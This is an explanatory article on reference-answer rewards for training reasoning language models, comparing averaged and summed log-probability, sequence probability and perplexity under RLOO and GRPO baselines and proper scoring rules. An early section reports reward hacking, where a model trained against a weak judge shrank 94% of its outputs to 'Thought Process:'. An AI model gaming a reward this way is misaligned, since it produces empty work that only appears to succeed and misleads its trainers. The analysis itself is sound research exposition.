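# Per-token averaging versus summed log-probability in reference-answer rewards

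## What is a reference-answer reward, and how is it computed?

A reference-answer reward is a training signal that gives a language model a higher score for reasoning that makes a known good answer more probable. The model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every step it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. To compute the reward, the trainer lets the model reason about a question and then looks up the probability the model gives to the known answer.

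The stored answer usually has several tokens, sometimes hundreds, each with its own probability, but training needs a single number. One can average the probabilities, multiply them, or add up their logarithms, and the choice affects what the model learns.

Below, x is the prompt, z is the reasoning trace (the text the model writes before its answer), and y is the reference answer (the good answer stored with the prompt), which is n tokens long.

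### Training without a checker

The usual way to train reasoning is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes a trace and a final answer, and a program compares the answer with an answer key. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded responses more likely. This works well for school mathematics, where the answer is often an integer, and for code, where the checker can run tests.

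Elsewhere the checker is the weak point. If the answer key lists 8/5, a program that compares strings will reject 1.6, which is also correct. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that rule-based checkers accept 86 to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35 to 58% on general-science questions. A second language model can act as the judge, but judges tend to accept wrong answers. One accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers on the MATH-500 benchmark, and some approve a response consisting only of a colon. A model can learn to exploit these errors during training. In one run against a weak judge, 94% of the outputs shrank to the words "Thought Process:".

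Some data has no short answer to compare. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) count data as unverifiable when no reasonably simple automatic procedure can verify the ground-truth answer. Their main example is mathematical proofs. Plenty of such data comes with good answers, and a reference-answer reward is a way to use it.

The link to ordinary checking is quite direct. Suppose a checker accepts only an answer identical to y, token for token. After trace z, the model samples an answer a, which earns 1 if it equals y. The expected reward is then simply the probability of y:

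$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,z)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{a=y\}\big]=\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)$$

Here π_θ is the model, with parameters θ. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, use the right-hand side as the reward and call the method VeriFree. If the model has a 30% chance of producing the reference answer after a given trace, the checker gives a reward of 1 on some draws and 0 on others, whereas VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. The average reward is the same and the noise is lower, and Zhou and colleagues prove that both hold for the resulting gradient estimates.

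The equivalence holds only when there is a single correct string. With 8/5 as the reference, a trace that leads the model towards 1.6 gets little credit, so the reward still penalizes some correct answers, as exact matching does. Gupta and Joshi point this out. In an encouraging early measurement, *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared an averaged version of the reward with human labels of correctness on general-domain data. Its ROC-AUC, the chance that a random correct response scores higher than a random wrong one, was about 0.90, compared with 0.61 for a rule-based checker and 0.69 for a model-based one.

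### Scoring one trace

The trainer first samples several traces for a prompt; Zhou and colleagues sample eight. The prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer between opening and closing answer tags, and the trace is everything before the opening tag.

Cutting there takes some care because the angle bracket at the end of the opening tag can merge with whatever follows it, so the same text may split into different tokens before the model's own answer and before the reference. Zhou and colleagues therefore end the trace one character early, after "answer" and before the bracket. Standard vocabularies have no token in which that bracket follows an "r", so a token boundary always falls there. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, cut at the same place for Llama and Qwen models. Generation can stop at the cut, so that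 the model never writes its own answer. Yu and colleagues instead let the model finish and then replace its answer with the reference. *GeneralThinker* (2026) similarly replaces the contents of the box in which the model puts its final result.

Next, the trainer appends the reference answer and feeds prompt, trace and reference to the model as one text. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, processes all positions of an existing text at once and outputs a distribution over the next token at each of them. From these distributions the trainer reads off the probability of every reference token:

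$$p_t=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})$$

The symbol y_{<t} stands for the reference tokens before position t. Each p_t is therefore conditional on the earlier reference tokens, even where the model would have written something else. If the model strongly prefers a different opening word, the first reference token scores badly, but the later ones may still score well.

This step takes little compute because it needs only one forward pass and generates no new text. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025) report in *NOVER* that it takes about 5% of total training time. Most methods score with the model being trained, but NOVER uses a lagging copy, which it moves towards the current model every 100 steps.

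### Five ways to combine the token probabilities

The example in the last column has three reference tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, which Yu and colleagues use to illustrate the problem. Logarithms are natural.

| Quantity | Formula | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | $P=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p_t$ | 0 to 1 | 0.0063 |
| Summed log-probability | $S=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_t=\log P$ | below 0 | −5.07 |
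| Mean log-probability | $L=S/n$ | below 0 | −1.69 |
| Mean token probability | $M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}p_t$ | 0 to 1 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity | $\exp(-L)=P^{-1/n}$ | 1 and above | 5.41 |

The first token accounts for −4.61 of the −5.07 in the summed log-probability and brings the sequence probability well below 1%. The mean token probability stays above one half, because one bad token out of three can lower it by at most 1/3. The formulas can therefore rank the same traces differently. Perplexity is the mean log-probability on another scale, where lower is better instead of higher. A perplexity of 5.41 means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, about the same as if it had been choosing among five or six equally likely tokens.

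VeriFree uses the sequence probability as the reward. RLPR, the method of Yu and colleagues, takes the mean token probability, subtracts the reference's score without a trace, and clips the difference to between 0 and 1. Kwiatkowski and colleagues test both the summed and the mean log-probability as rewards, alongside the earlier methods. *GeneralThinker* also uses the summed log-probability.

JEPO, from Tang and colleagues, uses the summed log-probability too, in two forms. The simple form scores each trace separately. The other computes one number for G traces together:

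$$\log\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z_i)$$

Tang and colleagues use the second form because they want to raise the model's overall chance of producing y, averaged over all the traces it might write. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality, the J in JEPO), so averaging the separate scores gives an underestimate. Averaging before taking the logarithm narrows the gap, and using more traces narrows it further.

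NOVER begins with perplexity but adds a factor for the length of the trace, written |z|:

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{S}{n\,N(|z|)}\right),\qquad N(|z|)=\max(1,\,1+\log|z|)$$

With a trace of 300 tokens, N is about 6.7, and the 5.41 of the example becomes 1.29. The size of this number varied so much between samples that training became unstable, so *NOVER* sorts the traces for each prompt by it, from lowest to highest, and bases the reward on rank. For tasks with one objectively correct answer, the best trace gets 1 and the rest get 0. For open-ended tasks, the reward decreases in equal steps from the best trace to the worst.

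### The trace term and the answer term

Training uses these scores to update the model's parameters. It cannot differentiate through the sampling of a trace, because each sampled token is a discrete choice, so it uses the policy gradient instead. For each trace z, the trainer computes ∇log π_θ(z | x), the direction in parameter space that makes the trace more likely. It then takes a step in that direction, scaled by the reward, so that high-scoring traces gain probability at the expense of the others.

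With a reference-answer reward there is a complication: the model being trained also supplies the score. A change in θ alters which traces the model writes, and it alters the reward of a given trace as well. Write R_θ(z) for the reward. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward,

$$J(\theta)=\sum_z \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,R_\theta(z)$$

The product rule gives two sums, one with ∇π_θ(z | x) and one with ∇R_θ(z). Since ∇π = π∇log π, both are averages over sampled traces:

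$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\underbrace{R_\theta(z)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)}_{\text{trace term}}+\underbrace{\nabla R_\theta(z)}_{\text{answer term}}\big]$$

The trace term changes which traces the model writes. The answer term trains the model directly on the reference tokens, given the trace it has written. This resembles supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues derive this split into two terms for any reward that depends on the model.

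The reward formula determines the weight of the answer term. For the summed log-probability, ∇R is ∇log π_θ(y | x, z), so the weight is 1. For the mean log-probability, the weight is 1/n. For the sequence probability, the weight equals that probability, 0.0063 in the example, so VeriFree hardly trains on the reference after a trace that makes it improbable. For the mean token probability, each reference token has its own weight, p_t/n, which is largest for the tokens the model already predicts well.

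Zhou and colleagues think the fixed weight of 1 is a mistake. If the model reasons its way to 7 apples and the reference is 6, JEPO still trains it to write 6 after that trace, which they hypothesize could teach it to ignore its own reasoning. Tang and colleagues tune the weight, and found that a coefficient between 0 and 0.01 tends to work for short answers, while a value around 1 was important for longer ones. In their group form, the answer term also gives more weight to better traces, because differentiating the logarithm of the average sequence probability scales each trace's contribution by its share of the group's total.

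Only some methods have an answer term. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) compare the updates in a table in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. VeriFree, JEPO and the log-probability rewards of Kwiatkowski and colleagues train on the reference answer. RLPR and NOVER treat the reward as a fixed number and apply it to the whole sampled response, including the model's own answer. If the reference is 8/5 and the model wrote 1.6 after a trace that scored well, RLPR makes 1.6 more likely, whereas VeriFree makes 8/5 more likely.

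The derivation by Kwiatkowski and colleagues gives their mean-token-probability reward an answer term that the original RLPR lacks, so results for one may not hold for the other.

### Comparing traces within a group

Log-probabilities are never positive, so using them directly as rewards would lower the probability of every sampled trace, though somewhat less for good traces than for bad ones. The methods therefore sample a group of G traces for the same prompt and compare their rewards to get an advantage for each trace. This advantage replaces R_θ(z) in the trace term, so a trace becomes more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

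The leave-one-out baseline subtracts the mean reward of the other traces:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied the leave-one-out baseline to language models under the name RLOO. Subtracting a baseline does not change the average gradient. The probabilities of all possible traces add up to 1 for any θ, so the average of ∇log π_θ(z | x) is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by a constant. The baseline only has to be independent of the trace it applies to, which is why it leaves out that trace's own reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

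Group standardisation, the rule in the widely used algorithm GRPO, subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by its standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Implementations often add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Including the trace's own reward in the mean makes little difference, since it only multiplies every advantage by (G−1)/G. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more. For example, if four traces have rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the best has a leave-one-out advantage of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and a standardised advantage of 0.3/0.187, or about 1.6. The standardised advantage would still be 1.6 if all four rewards were ten times smaller. For the same reason, dividing a reward by the reference length can cancel out.

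VeriFree uses the leave-one-out baseline, as do Kwiatkowski and colleagues for every reward except JEPO's. NOVER standardises its rewards. JEPO combines the two methods by subtracting a leave-one-out version of its group score and dividing by the standard deviation, then clips the result to between −1 and 1. VeriFree applies the baseline only to the trace term, so a below-average trace becomes less likely, while the answer term still weakly trains the model to give the reference answer after that trace.

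All of this relies on rewards within a group differing because some traces reason better than others, which may not be the case for long traces. In *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration*, Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) scored traces of increasing length on two question-answering benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. As the traces grew longer, the rewards for correct and incorrect answers moved closer together, and the spread within each group shrank. Standardisation would scale these small differences up to full-sized advantages whether or not they reflected better reasoning. RLPR guards against this by discarding any group whose standard deviation falls below half of a running average, but Kao and colleagues note that the model has already used computation to write the traces by then.

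## How do the formulas rank traces written for the same prompt?

Most of the formulas rank traces for the same prompt in the same order. All the traces are scored against the same reference answer, so its length n is fixed. The logarithm increases with its argument, so a trace with a higher sequence probability P also has a higher summed log-probability S. Dividing S by n gives the mean log-probability L and keeps the order. The exponential of L also keeps the order, and it equals the n-th root of P, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Perplexity is 1 divided by that root, so the same ranking runs from lowest perplexity to highest.

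The mean token probability M can reverse this order. Suppose one trace gives the three reference tokens probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and another gives each of them 0.3. The first trace scores better on M (0.54 against 0.30) but worse on sequence probability (0.0063 against 0.027), summed log-probability (−5.07 against −3.61) and perplexity (5.41 against 3.33).

M depends only on the sum of the token probabilities. For a given sum, the product is largest when the probabilities are all equal, so P, S and L are higher for a trace that makes every token moderately likely, while M can be higher for one that makes most tokens nearly certain and leaves one with a probability near zero. The rankings can differ with as few as two tokens, since (0.9, 0.1) scores higher than (0.4, 0.4) on M but lower on P. With a one-token reference, M equals P, so they rank traces identically.

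P, S and L still agree after a baseline score is subtracted. In *Native Reasoning Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) subtract the reference's score after an empty trace and set negative results to zero, much as RLPR does. A trace scores higher than the empty trace on P exactly when it does on S and L, so the same traces are set to zero under all three formulas. Under M, different traces may be set to zero.

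### Rewards based on rank

NOVER rewards traces by their perplexity rank, so replacing perplexity with P, S or L, which rank the traces the same way, would leave every reward unchanged.

Ranking also discards the distances between traces. If only the best trace in one of NOVER's groups of eight earns a reward, group standardisation gives it an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others −0.38, however large or small the gap between the best trace and the rest. If the reward falls in equal steps from the best trace to the worst, the advantages run from 1.53 to −1.53. *NOVER* adds an efficiency reward that also depends only on comparisons, since it equals the share of the other traces that are both longer and worse at predicting the reference.

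NOVER corrects perplexity for the length of the trace, so it can rank traces differently from plain perplexity. Suppose the reference has a mean log-probability of −1.0 after a 100-token trace and −1.2 after a 1,000-token trace. The plain perplexities are 2.72 and 3.32, so the short trace predicts the reference better. After the length correction they become 1.20 and 1.16, and the long trace ranks first. The formulas are guaranteed to agree only if the traces have equal length or the same correction is applied to the logarithm each time.

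### How far apart the rewards are

The size of the gaps between rewards affects methods that use the reward's value rather than its rank. The derivative of the reward with respect to one token probability p shows how much the reward changes when that probability changes slightly. The last three columns list this derivative for the trace with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Reward | Derivative | At 0.01 | At 0.7 | At 0.9 |
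|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | $1/n$ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Summed log-probability | $1/p$ | 100 | 1.43 | 1.11 |
| Mean log-probability | $1/(np)$ | 33 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| n-th root of P | $P^{1/n}/(np)$ | 6.2 | 0.088 | 0.068 |
| Sequence probability | $P/p$ | 0.63 | 0.0090 | 0.0070 |

With M, raising a token's probability by 0.01 adds the same amount to the reward for any token. In every other row, a very small increase adds 90 times as much for a token at 0.01 as for a token at 0.9. The amounts added in these rows differ only by a factor that applies to the whole trace. For the sequence probability, that factor is P, so differences between two poor traces nearly vanish. For the summed log-probability, the factor is 1, and doubling a token's probability adds 0.69 to the reward however poor the trace is.

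The table shows how this affects training by giving the advantage of each trace in a made-up group of four, after group standardisation. S and L share a column because standardisation cancels the division by n. The last column uses a reward that falls in equal steps down a ranking of the traces by perplexity.

| Trace | Token probabilities | M | S or L | n-th root of P | P | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
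| A | 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | +0.04 | −1.22 | −0.96 | −0.68 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 | +0.13 | −0.12 | −0.32 | −0.51 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | −1.49 | −0.23 | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | +1.32 | +1.57 | +1.68 | +1.73 | +1.34 |

All the formulas reward trace D, but they differ in which trace they discourage most. M strongly discourages C and barely affects A, while the log-probabilities strongly discourage A and barely discourage C. The sequence probability discourages A, B and C about equally, much like a checker that accepted only D's answer.

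### Synonyms and errors

Yu and colleagues use traces A and B to argue for the mean token probability, M. The traces differ only in the probability of the first reference token, which is 0.01 for A and 0.05 for B. Such a difference can arise for a trivial reason, for example when the model gives a synonym more probability than the reference word and one trace happens to contain the reference's wording. The product still rises fivefold, from 0.0063 to 0.0315, while M rises only from 0.537 to 0.550.

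Training uses differences rather than the ratios for which the argument holds. In the group above, the gap between the advantages of A and B is 0.09 under M, 0.16 under P, 0.64 under the n-th root and 1.09 under the log-probabilities. The overreaction therefore occurs mainly with the logarithm, and it affects the product little as long as the group contains a much better trace. If the group contained only A and B, standardisation would give them −1 and +1 under every formula, including M.

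Yu and colleagues define the reward they compare with M as the n-th root of the product of the token probabilities, but their argument is about the product itself. They point out that raising one token's probability from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ makes the reward ten times larger, and that long references are more likely to contain such an improbable token. Under the n-th root, the same change multiplies the reward by only 10^(1/n), which is 1.26 for a ten-token reference, so the root already removes much of the sensitivity they describe.

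An unusual word does not distort the comparison between traces if it is equally improbable after each one. With the summed log-probability, a token with probability 0.01 after every trace adds −4.61 to every reward, and subtracting the baseline removes it exactly. With the sequence probability, the same token divides every reward by 100. Group standardisation undoes this scaling, but a leave-one-out baseline does not. The problem Yu and colleagues are concerned about arises only if a token's probability is low and also varies between traces for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reasoning.

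A very improbable token may mark a real error. Suppose the reference is a ten-token sentence stating that a reaction is exothermic, and a trace concludes that it is endothermic. Most of the sentence remains easy to predict, but the probability of one token might fall from 0.95 to 0.01 because of the mistake. That lowers the trace's mean token probability by 0.094 and its summed log-probability by 4.55. Yu and colleagues give an example of this kind, in which a response that put two options in the wrong order scored much lower on one token of the reference.

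Wang and colleagues make this argument more generally. They consider the geometric mean more robust than the arithmetic mean because a single token with probability near zero lowers the whole reward, so the model has to do well on every token. Yu and colleagues avoid products because of this same sensitivity. The formulas alone can't settle the disagreement, because a rejected synonym and a wrong conclusion can produce exactly the same list of probabilities. Settling it requires measuring which of the two is more common among the tokens whose probabilities vary.

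### The test against human labels

Yu and colleagues measured something close to this in the study where they found an ROC-AUC of about 0.90 for the mean token probability on general-domain data. They took prompts from a mathematics dataset and from WebInstruct, a collection of questions from many subjects, and sampled eight responses to each prompt with a publicly released model. Human annotators marked every response as correct or incorrect. From the prompts with both correct and incorrect responses, the researchers randomly selected 50 per dataset. They then ranked the responses to each prompt by each reward and checked how well the ranking separated correct responses from incorrect ones.

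The checkers did far better on mathematics than on general questions. In mathematics, the rule-based checker scored 0.95 and General-Verifier, a language model trained to judge answers, scored 0.92. The mean token probability improved on General-Verifier by at least 2% in mathematics and 20% on general questions, even when the probabilities came from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. Larger models did better still on general questions but had little room to improve in mathematics.

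The scores correlated only weakly with the length of the response and with entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty while writing it. The average rank correlations were −0.060 and 0.059, respectively, and only 8% of prompts had a p-value below 0.05, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

The mean token probability also scored higher than sequence likelihood in both domains. This is evidence for M, though not for the synonym argument. ROC-AUC depends only on order, so when responses are ranked separately for each prompt, the product, its n-th root and the log-probabilities must all get the same score. M also ranks traces A and B in the same order, so pairs like them cannot have contributed to the difference. M's advantage must come from pairs where it ranked a correct response above an incorrect one and the product did the opposite. This suggests that, at least on these questions,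 one very improbable token more often reflected wording than a wrong answer.

The test was small, with at most 400 responses per dataset, all from one model. It cannot show whether the rewards are well spaced, which matters in training, although the mean also did better in Yu and colleagues' training ablation.

### What each reward maximises

Each formula also corresponds to a different goal. Maximising the expected sequence probability maximises the chance of an exact match, which follows from its equivalence with a strict checker. Maximising the summed log-probability maximises the logarithmic score, a standard measure of probabilistic forecasts. Kwiatkowski and colleagues favour it partly because language models are pretrained on the same quantity, the log-probability of the next token.

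If the model guesses the reference one token at a time and is shown the correct token after each guess, it guesses token t correctly with probability p_t. The mean token probability, M, is therefore the expected share of tokens it guesses correctly. For trace A, that is 1.61 tokens out of 3, or 54%. When the model writes an answer by itself, without these corrections, it reproduces the whole reference only 0.63% of the time.

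These goals can conflict even when the formulas rank individual traces identically, because training changes how often the model writes each trace. Suppose one model's traces all give the reference a probability of 0.5, while another's give it 0.9 in 60% of cases and 0.001 in the other 40%. The second model has the higher expected sequence probability, 0.54 against 0.50, but its expected log-probability is far lower, −2.83 against −0.69, because the logarithm heavily penalises the traces at 0.001. The summed log-probability therefore favours the first model, even though the second usually gives the reference a higher probability. JEPO's group reward averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, so with a large enough group it favours the second model, as the sequence probability does, since log 0.54 is greater than log 0.50.

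### Proper scoring rules and overconfidence

Meteorologists and statisticians have long studied how to score probabilities against what actually happened. Wilson (2008), in *Another look at proper scoring rules for probability forecasts*, calls a score proper if forecasters do best by predicting what they truly believe about the weather, and strictly proper if nothing else does as well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back at least to 1952 and state it formally. Let q be the true distribution over outcomes, p the forecast, and s(p, i) the score when outcome i occurs. The score is proper if

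$$\sum_i q_i\,s(q,i)\;\ge\;\sum_i q_i\,s(p,i)\quad\text{for all } p \text{ and } q,$$

and strictly proper if equality holds only when p = q.

The logarithmic score is strictly proper. A linear score, which simply pays out the probability given to the outcome, is not. Suppose that across many similar questions the reference answer is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, and that the model cannot tell the questions apart. If it gives "yes" a probability of p, its expected linear score is

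$$0.7\,p+0.3\,(1-p)=0.3+0.4\,p.$$

This keeps rising until p reaches 1. The honest forecast of 0.7 gets 0.58, and a forecast of 1 gets 0.70. Under the logarithmic score, the honest forecast gets −0.61 and a forecast of 0.99 gets −1.39.

This affects training through the answer term. A model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits. In this example, the average push on the logit for "yes" under the linear reward is 0.4p(1−p), which is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so training keeps raising the model's confidence. Under the log-probability, the push is 0.7 − p, which is zero at p = 0.7 and negative above it.

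A one-token answer makes the sequence probability and the mean token probability the same linear score. For longer answers, the sequence probability is linear in the probability of the whole answer, and the mean token probability is linear in each token, so both reward overconfidence. No clever rescaling of the probability avoids this. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, cite a 1979 theorem by Bernardo: a proper score that looks only at the probability of the observed outcome must be a multiple of its logarithm, plus a term that does not depend on the forecast. (The theorem needs at least three possible outcomes, which any vocabulary provides.)

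The multiple has to be the same for every outcome, but the mean log-probability divides by the length of the answer, so its multiple varies with length. If half the references are one token long and half are four, the best strategy under the mean is to give each answer a probability proportional to its frequency divided by its length. That gives the short answer 80% and the long one 20%, although they are equally common. Under the summed log-probability, the best split is 50% each. The mean log-probability is thus a proper score only when the possible answers are equally long, even though it ranks traces exactly as the sum does.

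Overconfidence can also enter through the trace term. In the yes-or-no example, a trace that ends by committing firmly to "yes" has an expected linear reward of 0.70, while one that leaves the probability of "yes" at 70% has an expected reward of 0.58. Training would therefore make the committed trace more likely, even in a method such as RLPR, which has no answer term for the reference.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the model is for. Someone who only wants correct answers should want the model to say "yes" every time, since it will be right in 70% of cases instead of 58%, but someone who wants to use the model's probabilities should not. As expected, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that models trained on probability rewards had much worse perplexity than models given ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

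The logarithmic score has its own critics. Shao and colleagues note the long-standing complaints that it has no lower limit and reacts strongly to small changes in the forecast, which is essentially what Yu and colleagues object to. One alternative is the Brier score, which repairs the linear score by subtracting a penalty for concentrated forecasts:

$$s(p,i)=2p_i-\sum_j p_j^2$$

In the example, being honest scores 0.58 and claiming certainty scores 0.40. The sum runs over all possible outcomes, which is infeasible for whole answers but easy for single tokens, because the model already computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Shao and colleagues therefore added up separate scores for each token, which keeps the total strictly proper. They trained translation and summarisation models this way and fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They report that simply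 replacing the logarithmic loss could substantially improve the generated text. Used as a reference-answer reward, such a sum would be proper, and each token would contribute between −1 and 1.

A linear score can be useful for training even though it is improper. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared objectives for supervised fine-tuning across 8 base models and 27 benchmarks. Maximising the token probability itself consistently beat maximising its logarithm where the model was already strong. The logarithm worked better where the model was weak, and neither was reliably better in between. The derivatives fit this pattern. For a reference token with probability 0.01, the gradient on its logit is 0.99 under the logarithm but only 0.0099 under the linear objective, so the linear objective mostly ignores tokens the model considers unlikely. This helps if a capable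 model is right to give those tokens low probability, but it does harm if the model still has to learn them. Li and colleagues trained on fixed examples, without sampled traces, so their result is relevant to the answer term but doesn't show which formula ranks traces best.

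## Which prompts and reference lengths receive the largest updates?

The ranking of traces within a group determines which of them become more likely. Each training step adds up the gradients of many prompts, so a prompt's influence relative to the others depends on the size of its advantages. Zhou and colleagues use 16 prompts per step, and Yu and colleagues collect traces for 768 prompts at a time. The summed log-probability S and the mean log-probability L rank a prompt's traces identically but differ by a factor of n, the number of tokens in the reference, so they can give short and long references very different weights within a step.

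The overall scale of the rewards matters much less. Kwiatkowski and colleagues train with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of its gradient size, and they cap the norm of the whole gradient at 1. Multiplying every reward by the same number therefore changes little, so if every reference had 50 tokens, S and L would produce nearly the same model.

### When the reference length cancels

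All traces in a group share one reference, so L is S divided by the same n for each of them. The group's mean and its standard deviation shrink by that factor too, and group standardisation removes it:

$$\frac{L_i-\operatorname{mean}(L)}{\operatorname{std}(L)}=\frac{\tfrac1n\,\big(S_i-\operatorname{mean}(S)\big)}{\tfrac1n\,\operatorname{std}(S)}=\frac{S_i-\operatorname{mean}(S)}{\operatorname{std}(S)}$$

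Under GRPO the two rewards give every trace the same advantage, and therefore the same trace term. The same is true if the rewards use token probabilities instead of their logarithms, which is why Yu and colleagues, who average token probabilities, call dividing by length redundant for GRPO.

*GeneralThinker* would train identically if its summed log-probability were replaced with the mean. It standardises rewards within the group without adding a constant to the denominator, and it treats the rewards as fixed numbers, so it has no answer term. It also adjusts the advantage of individual trace tokens, but each adjustment is a fraction of the trace's own advantage.

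Standardisation cancels a scaling factor only if every reward in the group shares it. The n-th root of the sequence probability is not a constant multiple of the sequence probability, so standardisation does not make those two rewards equivalent.

### A short reference and a long one

A leave-one-out baseline does not rescale the rewards, so the advantages from L are 1/n times those from S. The same is true for versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, such as Dr. GRPO, which Zhou and colleagues use for their checker-based baseline. Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe dividing by length as weighting the examples in the dataset differently.

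Whether that weighting is sensible depends on how many reference tokens the reasoning affects. The table compares a prompt that has a 5-token reference with one that has a 200-token reference. For each prompt, it gives the gap between a good and a bad sampled trace in nats (natural-log units). Adding 0.1 nat to a log-probability multiplies the probability by about 1.1, and 1 nat multiplies it by about 2.7.

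| Effect of the better trace | Gap in S, 5 tokens | Gap in S, 200 tokens | Gap in L, 5 tokens | Gap in L, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.1 nat to every token | 0.5 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Adds 1 nat to each of two tokens | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.01 |

With two traces per group, the leave-one-out advantages are plus and minus these gaps. In the first row, the sum gives the long reference 40 times the weight of the short one, while the mean weights them equally. In the second row, the sum weights them equally, while the mean gives the short reference 40 times the weight of the long one.

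Under both rules, the size of an update can depend on the length of the reference. The first row might describe a proof, where a good plan makes every line a little easier to predict. The second might describe a long explanation in which only a number and a name depend on the reasoning. A length-neutral rule would divide by the number of tokens the reasoning affects, but that number varies from prompt to prompt and the trainer does not know it in advance.

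The mean token probability M also divides by n, so it behaves like L here. Raising the probabilities of two tokens from 0.30 to 0.82, a gain of 1 nat each, increases M by 0.21 for the 5-token reference and by 0.005 for the 200-token one.

Group standardisation makes the advantages equally large in all four cases. A difference of 0.01 nat then counts as much as one of 20 nats, even if the smaller difference is only noise.

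### Other ways for length to matter

Some algorithms normalise over the whole batch instead of over each group. Yu and colleagues mention REINFORCE++ as an algorithm for which dividing by length could be crucial, and the two prompts show why. Suppose the model gives the references about −1 nat per token, and the better trace adds 0.1 nat to each token. The summed log-probabilities are then −4.75 and −5.25 for the short reference, and −190 and −210 for the long one. Subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation gives these advantages:

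| Trace | From S | From L |
|---|---|---|
| Short reference, better trace | +1.000 | +1 |
| Short reference, worse trace | +0.995 | −1 |
| Long reference, better trace | −0.895 | +1 |
| Long reference, worse trace | −1.100 | −1 |

With S, the trainer makes both traces for the short reference more likely and both traces for the long one less likely, almost regardless of their quality. These effects cancel on average over many samples, for the same reason that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. But with only a few traces per prompt, they add far more noise than the 0.005 difference between the two traces for the short reference. The mean log-probability avoids the problem in this example because both references are equally hard per token. *Residual Advantage* (2026) uses both GRPO and REINFORCE++ with an ordinary answer checker. For REINFORCE++, it computes the batch statistics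 over response tokens, so long responses also have more influence on the mean and standard deviation.

A constant in the denominator is another, usually harmless, exception. If the trainer divides by the standard deviation plus ε, the advantages from the mean log-probability become

$$\frac{L_i-\operatorname{mean}(L)}{\operatorname{std}(L)+\varepsilon}=\frac{S_i-\operatorname{mean}(S)}{\operatorname{std}(S)+n\varepsilon}$$

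Dividing by the reference length n therefore has the same effect as multiplying the constant ε by n. *Residual Advantage* sets ε to 10⁻⁶ for groups of eight. With a 200-token reference, nε is 0.0002, which is negligible when the summed log-probabilities differ by a nat or more.

The choice between S and L makes a larger difference when the reward includes extra terms. Tang and colleagues penalise responses that omit the phrase introducing the final answer. They found that a penalty of 10 was enough and that smaller ones made training less stable. If they added this penalty to the log-probability before standardising, it would be half as large as a gap of 20 in S but 100 times as large as the corresponding gap of 0.1 in L. They avoid this problem by standardising the penalty separately and then adding the two advantages. Yu and colleagues do much the same when they combine a rule-based checker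 with the mean token probability.

An added term can become the entire signal. In *Residual Advantage*, a correct response loses reward if it is too long, and the trainer applies this deduction before standardising. A group of all-correct answers can therefore produce full-sized advantages from length differences alone. An added term could dominate a reference-answer reward in the same way if the reward's spread is very small, and dividing by n makes the spread smaller.

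Reference length also affects the relative strength of penalties in the loss when the trainer does not standardise. In their experiments on mathematics with checkable answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues penalise moving away from the original model with a coefficient of 0.001. Because the coefficient is the same for every reward, the penalty is n times stronger relative to L than to S.

Some trainers also divide each response's gradient by its number of tokens. This differs from dividing the reward by the reference length, but the two can overlap. Tang and colleagues tried dividing by the length of the trace alone and by the combined length of the trace and reference. For a trace of 300 tokens, the second rule divides by 305 with the short reference and by 500 with the long one. They found no significant difference in performance between the two rules.

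### Weighting tokens or weighting answers

Even when group standardisation makes the trace terms identical, the answer term still depends on n because the trainer does not standardise it. Each reference token keeps its weight of 1 under S and 1/n under L, so the weights for each answer add up to 1 under L.

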